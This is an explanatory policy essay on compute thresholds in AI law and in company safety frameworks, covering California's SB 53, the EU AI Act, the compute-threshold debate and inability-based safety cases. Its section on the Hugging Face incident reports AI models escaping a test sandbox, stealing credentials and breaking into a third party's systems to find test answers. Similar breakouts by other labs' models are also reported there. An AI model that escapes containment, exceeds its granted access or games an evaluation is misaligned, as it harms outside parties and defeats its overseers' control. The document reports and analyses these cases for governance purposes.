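A ceiling on training, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, holds only if few people own enough chips to break it. The laws now in force depend much less on scarcity. They set compute thresholds, amounts of training compute that a developer may exceed as long as it then meets extra duties.

### The main thresholds

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, set the first American threshold at 10^26 operations, about five times the number used to train GPT-4. A company that planned or carried out a larger training run had to tell the federal government about it, including how it protected the model from theft and what its safety tests found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, a month before Grok 3 crossed the 10^26 threshold.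 *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high thresholds in later American bills to Biden's order. None of the federal bills has become law.

The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk at a threshold ten times lower, 10^25 FLOP. A developer that crosses it has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and can argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer has to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model comparably capable. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers that neglect them.

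California uses Biden's threshold and adds a revenue test. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one must publish basic information about it on release and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarize its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. According to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), the requirements took effect on January 1, 2026.

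The compute total under SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. A model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain and another 5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is therefore over the threshold, though neither stage exceeds it alone. A startup that makes small changes to another developer's frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because only the compute the startup itself used counts toward that definition.

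Legislators narrowed SB 53 in 2025 to answer its opponents. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. Without that power, the threshold is hard to change. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that the state's Department of Technology must review technical developments every year, but the department can only recommend a new threshold, which the legislature would have to pass another law to adopt.

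New York and Illinois have since passed laws that were both inspired by California's, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 combined the 10^26 threshold with a test of training cost, and also covered some smaller models distilled from larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315 in early 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three states, describes all three laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

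| Rule | Training compute | Test of size | What crossing the threshold triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | 10^26 | None | Reports to the federal government | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test and reduce it | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Disclosure, a safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
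| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Aimed at large developers | A safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |

### Hooker's case against fixed thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the thresholds governments were adopting were shortsighted and unlikely to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing.

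Much of her evidence consists of small models that outperform large ones. Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023 with 180 billion parameters, performed worse than Llama 3 8B, which Meta released seven months later with 8 billion. The two models differ less in training compute than in size, because Meta trained its model on far more text. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, so the formula C ≈ 6ND gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama. A fivefold reduction in seven months is still very fast, but comparing an inefficient model with an efficient one overstates the typical rate.

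Hooker also objects that scaling laws predict loss, not the abilities that make a model dangerous. Regulators had given little justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26, and at the time hardly any model was above the higher number. A developer can also get more out of a model by distilling a larger one, training on synthetic data, or letting the model reason for longer when someone uses it, and a total for the main training run includes none of this. The EU's rules count compute used to make synthetic data. SB 53's definition lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other changes to the model, but not the compute that went into a teacher model.

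California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used a similar argument in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models.

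DeepSeek-R1 is an example of what worried Hooker. It was one of the strongest reasoning models when it came out in January 2025, and its training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold and a twenty-fifth of California's. The EU can still designate such a model, but California has no equivalent power, so R1 would be outside SB 53 however capable it was.

### What a filter has to get right

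Heim and Koessler accept many of the facts in Hooker's argument but disagree with Hooker about what a threshold is for. They see it as only an initial filter, which should never be used to measure how dangerous a model is or to decide which safeguards it needs.

A regulator needs a filter like this because direct tests of capability are expensive and can't be run until after training. Even then, a thorough evaluation takes experts weeks, and its result depends on how hard they try to bring out the model's abilities. A developer can calculate training compute in advance. Compute also tends to rise with the developer's budget, so a threshold keeps most small companies and universities out of the regulatory process.

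The regulator's choice comes down to a comparison of costs. Suppose examining a model costs *c*, a dangerous model would cause damage *h* that the examination would prevent, and models trained with a given amount of compute have probability *p* of being dangerous. Examining them is worthwhile if

p × h > c

If examining a model costs $1 million and catching a dangerous one prevents $1 billion in damage, the examination pays for itself once one model in a thousand is dangerous. The threshold should be set at the amount of training compute where the probability that a model is dangerous reaches that level.

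Such a filter depends on premise 1 of the argument from scarcity, that dangerous AI takes a lot of compute, at least as a tendency. If *p* did not rise with training compute, a regulator would do just as well by choosing models at random. While the threshold stays fixed, the filter also depends on premise 3, that the compute requirement does not fall much, because better methods raise *p* at every level of compute. An agency could keep up by revising the threshold on schedule, but a legislature that has to pass a new law each time may not keep up. The filter does not depend on premise 2, that the relevant actors can't get enough compute. If a hundred developers cross the threshold instead of five, examining their models costs twenty times as much but also prevents twenty times as much damage.

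California's revenue test relies on part of premise 2. The heavier duties in SB 53 apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, which makes sense if only rich companies can train frontier models. But renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost only about $70 million in 2024. A startup with a billion dollars from investors and no customers could therefore train a model well above the threshold without having to publish a safety framework or assess catastrophic risk. It would still have to report critical incidents, and it would still be illegal for it to make false statements about the risks.

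The comparison of costs also suggests that light duties should go with a low threshold, because *c* is smaller. Existing law does the opposite. California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, while the EU requires developers to test their models and reduce the risks, yet California's threshold is ten times as high. In its findings, the California legislature explained that it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". It also conceded that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. The legislature therefore did not claim that models below 10^26 FLOP would stay safe.

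Ziosi and her co-authors defend SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. Governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people unprotected, so the law makes companies disclose how they manage risk and gives the state some power to check. A compute threshold suits this purpose fairly well, because it only has to cover most of the companies with something to disclose. It suits incident reporting less well, since incidents can also involve models below the threshold.

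Some people who like the law's narrow scope have also criticized its fixed threshold. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a static threshold will miss new models that are equally powerful but need less compute, and will keep flagging older, less efficient ones. It assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, but language models' efficiency doubles faster, so the problem is more urgent than that figure implies.

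### The Hugging Face incident

SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California Assembly background paper for a legislative hearing, reports that OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected their isolated test environment to the internet, used it to get out, and targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's answers. They obtained credentials, took over computers belonging to others and reached parts of Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Only one of the two models had been publicly released at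 the time.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and Meta also disclosed a breakout. None of these triggered the law either, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

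"Threshold" here could refer to the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model or to the harm that makes an incident reportable. The wording of SB 53 points to the harm. It recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
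- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the July hack, and no public account puts the damage near $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of reportable incident. The fourth, which involves deception, is closer, since the models did get around OpenAI's controls. But exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception, and the models were taking a test that encouraged hacking, so a lawyer could argue either way. The Assembly's summary of the reporting duty omits the fourth kind, mentioning only death, injury and damage above $1 billion.

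The definition of harm therefore excluded the incident regardless of how much compute was used to train the two models, so lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25 or even 10^20 would not have made the hack reportable. The threshold might also have excluded it, since developers only have to report incidents that involve frontier models. That depends on how much compute OpenAI used to train the two models, which leading companies rarely disclose.

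State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, which Pho reports he thinks Newsom should have signed. SB 1047 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, along with a minimum training cost of $100 million. It would have required developers to report an incident within 72 hours if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. One way an incident could raise that risk was for a model to act on its own in ways no user had requested. The July hack would have been much more likely to qualify under that definition than under SB 53's.

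OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. According to Constantin, the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and wants the definition of such incidents to include "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The request for monitoring during training bears on compute because SB 53 defines a frontier model by the compute already used to train it. A model halfway through a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP is therefore arguably not yet a frontier model, even if it can already hack.

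Newsom's administration published its own recommendations on November 18 in a report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond". *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main ones. The state would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It would also set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make the compute threshold less important. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January.

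California could act against OpenAI without SB 53. Two days before the report came out, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and the state knew about this incident only because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to describe it.

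### Frontier models below the threshold

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the company's 2026 Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that some of these had been at the frontier. This is much better evidence against a fixed compute threshold than the Hugging Face incident, because it concerns the compute needed for a capable model rather than the legal definition of an incident.

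When Biden signed his order, its threshold of 10^26 FLOP was above every model then in use. Three years later, some frontier models are above it and others are below. Grok 4 is well above it, and so is Anthropic's Mythos if the forum estimate of about 10^27 FLOP is right, but other models that compete with the best are below it. A regulator who looked only at models above the threshold would see some of the most capable systems of 2026 and miss others made by the same company.

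The legal effect depends on whether McCandlish's figures cover all training or only pretraining. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, so a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining might still be a frontier model once the later stages are added. If his figures cover all training, most of SB 53's duties do not apply to those Claude models. Anthropic would still be a large frontier developer, and need a safety framework, as long as it had trained at least one model above the threshold. But the framework, risk summaries and incident reports only have to cover its frontier models. For models below the threshold, the law encourages incident reports but does not require them.

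The public loses little from this as long as Anthropic publishes safety information about its smaller models anyway, as it generally has. But a competitor using the same methods could decide not to, and the law was supposed to remove that choice. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them were reporting enough.

Heim and Koessler's position still holds after McCandlish's disclosure, since they expected regulators to adjust the threshold over time. The disclosure is a bigger problem for SB 53. Its threshold had been in force for less than a year when he spoke, and the people who could have quickly adjusted it had lost that power before the bill passed. Hooker's prediction that fixed thresholds would fail looks right for California's threshold, at least as a way to pick out the most capable models. It is less clearly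 right for the EU's, which is a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP that McCandlish mentioned, so a model could use much less compute than that and still be covered.

### The dispute over 10^25

In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that the United States adopt the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, in a federal law. The law would apply to developers that train models above that threshold and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the same criteria in the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The spending criterion would cover a rich company without customers, which SB 53 does not, but only if the company spends more than $1 billion a year.

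These developers would have to test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a report on those risks at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block or deter the release of a model that poses a significant catastrophic risk, and offers several options. It acknowledges that the FLOP needed to train dangerous models may fall and that the law might eventually need a threshold based on capability. Meanwhile, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

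A lower compute threshold would not address the gap that the July hack exposed. Anthropic's list of reportable incidents closely follows SB 53's, but it makes the theft of a model's parameters reportable even if nobody is hurt. A loss of control is still reportable only if somebody is hurt. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have been reportable under Anthropic's proposal either.

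David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the 10^25 threshold. In October he responded to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30 he pointed out that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of what leading models use, and argued that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than smaller firms and independent developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

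On compute alone, Sacks has a point. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which many startups can raise. The proposed duties are also much heavier than California's, so a mistake about whom to include would do more harm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. An analysis from Fudan University describes Amodei's essay as partly a message to investors about the advantages of complying early.

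The financial tests resolve most of this objection for now. An independent developer or an ordinary startup earns far less than $500 million from AI and spends far less than $1 billion on research, so Anthropic's framework would not apply to it however much compute it used. Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to answer, because Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry. In a few years, many software companies may earn $500 million from products with AI in them. If one of them spent $14 million to train a specialized model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have the same duties as OpenAI unless the agency had changed the criteria.

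McCandlish's disclosure weakens Sacks's comparison with the frontier. If some frontier models used less than 10^26 FLOP, they were within a factor of ten of Anthropic's proposed threshold, and the hundredfold gap applies only to the largest training runs. Raising the threshold to match those runs would exempt equally capable models trained with less compute.

Sacks and Anthropic also disagree about which models a safety law should cover. Sacks wants it limited to companies at the frontier, which implies a threshold that rises as training runs grow. Anthropic wants it to cover models that could do catastrophic harm, and a capability that was dangerous in 2026 will not become harmless just because newer models are better. According to the Assembly's hearing paper, Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic at first gave access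 only to selected organizations. Suppose Mythos took 10^27 FLOP to train and the compute needed for its abilities falls threefold a year. A developer could build a model with the same hacking abilities using less than 10^26 FLOP from about mid-2028, and less than 10^25 from about mid-2030. By then such a model would be far behind the frontier, and under Sacks's approach its developer would have no special duties.

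## Compute in company safety frameworks and safety cases

Legislators count FLOP because outsiders can check the total. AI companies can measure their own models more closely, and for a time several used effective compute to decide when a model needed new safety tests. They set out these rules in safety frameworks, documents that describe the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds one. A company that skips the tests on a slightly larger model assumes that the model is still too weak to do serious harm.

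### Arguing that a model is too weak

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Six British industries already use them. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues described what one might look like for advanced AI. The developer names the outcomes it has to prevent, such as terrorists using the model to make a biological weapon. It then argues that the chance of a catastrophe over a set period is below an acceptable level, for example 0.1 percent.

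In a safety case, a developer can argue from inability, by showing that the model could not cause the harm even if someone removed every restriction on it. The main alternative at present is to argue from control, by showing that safeguards would stop a model that might otherwise succeed. A model that is unable to cause the harm does not need those safeguards. Clymer and colleagues compare the two arguments to two reasons a robber might fail to steal a diamond: he is an infant, or he is in jail.

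To show inability, a red team (experts who act as attackers) lists the ways the model could cause the harm. Asking a model to build a real weapon would be dangerous, so the team designs safer "proxy tasks" that any model capable of building one should be able to do, such as answering questions about weapons development. Developers then train the model on human demonstrations of these tasks. If it still fails, they have to argue that the training would have revealed a hidden ability, that the model will not gain the ability later, and that attackers will not find a method the red team missed.

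Clymer and colleagues consider such tests practical and potentially strong evidence, but rate them "weak" on scalability. A system that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability and that developers will need other arguments as models improve. The companies did rely on inability at first. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

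A developer can use compute to avoid repeating all this work for every model. The crudest way is to infer from a model's size or age that it lacks dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) put any language model from 2018 in its lowest risk class, among models that "manifestly and obviously pose no risk of catastrophe". Few people would dispute that, because those models are so far from being dangerous.

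A developer can also assess a model by comparing it with a similar model it has already tested. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a distilled, fine-tuned or compressed version of a model below its "High" risk threshold, unless it has reason to think capability has risen significantly. A template framework from METR (2025) has a heading for "similarly safe or safer models". For models that don't exist yet, Clymer and colleagues suggest extrapolating the relationship between training compute and capability, and leaving a comfortable margin.

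### Tests at every 2x, 4x or 6x

Anthropic's 2023 policy based a testing schedule on this kind of extrapolation. The company would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. If a test showed warning signs and the necessary safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training.

It also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. Let T be the effective compute at which a dangerous capability appears. The warning tests should go off at T/6. In the worst case, a model passes just below that level and trains until the next test, at

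4 × T/6 = 2T/3

This leaves a factor of 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous, so training can continue for a while as the tests run.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) commits the company to testing as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubles or there is a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) sets a goal of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Its main text doesn't specify the size of the safety buffer, but a critical summary, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, gives it as at least sixfold. With a smaller buffer, a model could go from below the warning level to a dangerous level between two tests.

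Effective compute at the frontier has recently grown about fifteenfold a year. At that pace, it doubles in about three months, quadruples in six and grows sixfold in eight. Anthropic and Google DeepMind would therefore usually have had a test due under the three-month schedule before they reached the compute trigger, which mattered mostly for unusually large jumps in compute.

### What replaced the triggers

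In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. It kept the fourfold trigger but dropped the sixfold buffer, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, had the company first check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested comprehensively. A model qualified if it had at least four times the effective compute, as measured by automated tests in risky fields, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Otherwise, "no further testing is necessary." This rule came very close to a written inability argument based on compute. It sensibly guarded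 against small steps by comparing each model with the last one Anthropic had fully tested. Two successive threefold increases would trigger a comprehensive test, because together they would raise effective compute ninefold.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It reasons that if one developer pauses while others go ahead, the least careful developers set the pace.

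The rewritten policy also has no compute trigger for testing. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It publishes an additional analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analyzed, and within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy doesn't define "significantly" by any multiple of effective compute. This lets Anthropic respond to a dangerous improvement that a formula would miss, but also gives the company more room to decide that an improvement is not significant. Outsiders could not easily check the old formula either, since Anthropic did the measuring.

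Anthropic's policy still uses effective compute, now to measure the speed of progress. One of its thresholds for automated AI research is progress at twice the normal rate, for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold scaleup. In October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This puts the company close to the threshold, although researchers disagree about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

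OpenAI's 2025 framework has no compute trigger. The company tests every frontier model it plans to release, along with any other new or changed system that might become dangerous in a way existing safeguards do not cover. OpenAI also notes in the framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", in which case a trigger based on training compute is less useful.

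FLOP still matters to OpenAI's legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company complies with laws such as California's and the EU's, and it uses the legal compute thresholds. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation of its approach, does not depend on those thresholds. Google DeepMind has also replaced the 2024 version of its framework, which included the sixfold trigger.

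Developers now use direct capability tests for much of what they once judged by compute, and the results no longer always support an inability argument. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal test results and expert assessments. A developer that argues from inability has to show that the model cannot do something, so serious doubt defeats the argument even without proof that the model has the capability. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with critical capabilities needs safeguards even during development.

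Anthropic expects a similar change in its arguments about sabotage by its own models. It thinks the argument that a model will not commit serious sabotage can at first be simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers will probably need other evidence, such as monitoring, restrictions on what the model can access and tests of its tendency to deceive.

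### A sample case

The reasoning behind the fourfold trigger can be written as a short safety case:

- Model B used less than four times the effective compute of model A.
- Model A lacked capability X.
- Capability grows smoothly with effective compute.
- Therefore, model B lacks capability X.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if everything above it is true. Suppose X appears at 10^27 effective FLOP. Model A has 3 × 10^26 and fails the test. Model B has 3.5 times as much, or 1.05 × 10^27, and can do X. Capability grew smoothly from Model A to Model B but still passed the level at which X appears.

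The case also depends on A being at least a factor of four short of X. Anthropic's original buffer was supposed to guarantee this. With a sixfold buffer, the warning tests would have been triggered at about 1.7 × 10^26 effective FLOP, so A would already have triggered them. After Anthropic dropped the buffer, it still had to argue that A was "sufficiently" far below the threshold and to forecast informally how further training might change the results. It could also require a step smaller than fourfold for a model that was only just below the threshold. But no fixed number linked A's distance from danger to how much more compute B could use without a full test.

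Even if A has a fourfold margin, the case can fail if ability at a particular task rises much faster than general performance. For example, if a cyberattack takes 50 steps and all of them have to succeed, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the attack about 0.5 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time. A developer who had tested only the whole attack would have had almost no warning of this jump.

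Clymer and colleagues recommend testing the components of a dangerous task and easier versions of it, so that developers can see how far a model is from being able to do the full task. In this example, a test of single steps would have shown that A was already at 90 percent. This works less well if X depends on an ability that no component test measures, such as recovering from an unexpected failure halfway through the attack.

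Averages can also hide improvement in one field. If B was trained on much more computer code than A, its effective compute might be twice A's across a broad set of tests but ten times A's on hacking. Anthropic planned in 2025 to give extra weight to fields related to its risk thresholds, such as coding and science. This helps, but the weighted average can still stay below fourfold when one field is well above it.

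The claim that A lacked X was true only of A as the developer tested it, so improvements after training undermine it. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do. At the low end of the estimates Heim and Koessler cited, improvements after pretraining are equivalent to multiplying training compute by five. That exceeds the fourfold interval, so A could gain X without any increase in its pretraining compute. Anthropic's response was to retest after a set number of months. It said it had no metric precise enough to convert these improvements into effective compute.

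In 2023 Anthropic tried to allow for such improvements in advance. It counted a model as dangerous if techniques costing less than 1 percent as much as the original training could make it so. The reinforcement learning that taught DeepSeek's R1-Zero to reason took more than 20 percent, so a test that stopped at 1 percent could have missed much of the gain. In 2024 Anthropic replaced its fixed figures for such testing with a general requirement to match the effort that attackers would probably make.

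Tools cause a related problem because they can change what a model can do without changing the model. B might fail at an attack when it can only write text but succeed when it can run code, search the web and keep notes over several days. Letting it reason for longer, or letting many copies divide up the work, could have the same effect. None of this changes the effective compute used to train B. If the developer tested A without these tools, it can learn little from comparing A and B about whether B can do X with them. OpenAI's framework therefore covers major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing them to fine-tune it. If a developer has published a model's parameters, it can't withdraw the model when someone invents a better tool.

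The developer may also be wrong that B used less than four times A's effective compute. Suppose B's training took twice as many FLOP as A's, and the engineers believe their new methods are 1.5 times as efficient. They calculate a threefold increase and skip the comprehensive tests. If the methods are really 2.5 times as efficient, the increase is fivefold.

Measuring B's loss after training would catch some of these mistakes, but the measurement has to be precise. If both exponents in the scaling law are 0.3 and the developer divides additional compute evenly between parameters and text, tripling compute reduces the part of the loss that training can remove by 15 percent, and increasing compute fivefold reduces it by 21 percent. The developer has to distinguish between these two reductions using a limited set of test text, while also estimating how much of the loss no training could remove.

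Pretraining loss can also miss gains in capability. If OpenAI had measured effective compute only by pretraining loss, o3 would have counted as no increase over GPT-4o, even though it was much more capable, and a compute trigger would not have gone off.

A more defensible case would show that model A, after fine-tuning and with the best available tools, failed both the full task and easier versions of it by a measured margin. It would also show that model B improved by less than that margin on tests specific to X, and its conclusion would expire after a few months or when better tools appear. To show this, the developer has to run many of the tests on B that it hoped to avoid. The argument still saves work for a small update to a model far below any dangerous level. Near that level, testing B directly is safer, and it is practical for companies that release only a few frontier models a year.

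### What effective compute repairs

Effective compute does solve one problem with a fixed limit on training. Let R₀ be the FLOP that a capability needs with today's methods, and let m be the number of times more efficient methods have become since. The requirement in ordinary FLOP falls to R₀/m, so a model trained with C FLOP reaches the capability when

C ≥ R₀/m, or equivalently C × m ≥ R₀

A model's effective compute is C × m, and the amount it needs for a given capability, R₀, stays fixed. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and methods improve threefold a year, it will take 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in three years. A threshold of 10^26 ordinary FLOP would miss a model trained with that amount, but a threshold of 10^26 effective FLOP would catch it because each operation would count 27 times. The assumption that a capability requires a fixed amount of compute can therefore be roughly true for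 effective FLOP, though it is false for ordinary FLOP.

It is only roughly true because m varies by task. Methods that make a model three times as efficient at predicting text may make it ten times as efficient at programming, so R₀ would still fall for programming if the developer measured m by text prediction. Sometimes m has no value. Anthropic defined an increase of K in effective compute as an improvement equal to training the baseline model with K times as much compute. If a new method brings the loss below the lowest level the baseline could reach, no K is large enough.

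The greater difficulty is that a developer can learn m only after training a model with the new methods, by finding out how much compute the old ones would have needed to do as well. It knows C before training starts, since it can multiply the speed of its chips by the length of the run. A developer can still use effective compute to decide whether a model needs a more thorough examination, but the figure largely summarizes tests on that model, so it adds little independent evidence that the model is safe.

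Developers can estimate m in advance by trying new methods on small models, but the estimate will be too low for any method that saves more compute as training runs grow, as the transformer did. A developer that doubled its training compute and predicted a 1.8-fold efficiency gain from small runs would expect effective compute to rise 3.6-fold, just below Anthropic's old trigger. If the gain at full scale were fivefold, effective compute would rise tenfold, and the developer would find this out only by testing the model during or after training.

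## Rules designed for a falling compute requirement

Effective compute adjusts for better methods, but a regulator can't calculate it until the developer has trained the model. Lawmakers and researchers have suggested other ways to deal with a falling compute requirement. A law could let officials move the threshold, or cover large developers or capable models regardless of how much compute they use. It could also limit the compute that companies use for research, or restrict research that makes training more efficient.

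### Thresholds that move

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP without a new law. Article 51 of the act requires it to do so when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make a change necessary. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three months.

California's procedure is slower because only the legislature can change SB 53's definitions. The California Department of Technology must make its first yearly recommendations by January 1, 2027, and a bill passed that year would normally take effect in January 2028.

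If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls 1.7-fold in six months and ninefold in two years. If it falls tenfold a year, a threshold based on two-year-old evidence is a hundred times too high.

A threshold that officials can revise still relies on premise 1, but it doesn't need premise 3 if they revise it quickly enough. They also have to revise it in the right direction, and SB 53 leaves some doubt about which direction that is. The department's task is to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Because the largest training runs keep growing, the department could reasonably recommend a higher threshold, even though reproducing older capabilities takes less compute each year.

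The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on all three and capability tests do badly, so the department has good reason to keep some kind of compute threshold.

A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would move automatically and keep a regulator's workload stable. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. The number of new models above each of these fixed thresholds grows every year, whereas that relative threshold would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year.

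The relative threshold suits a regulator who mainly wants to see new capabilities when they first appear, usually in the largest runs, but it is a poor way to follow them as they spread. If the largest run grows fivefold a year while the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold, the ratio of the threshold to that requirement grows 15-fold a year. Like the frontier-only law that Sacks wants, a relative threshold would stop covering older capabilities, however dangerous they were.

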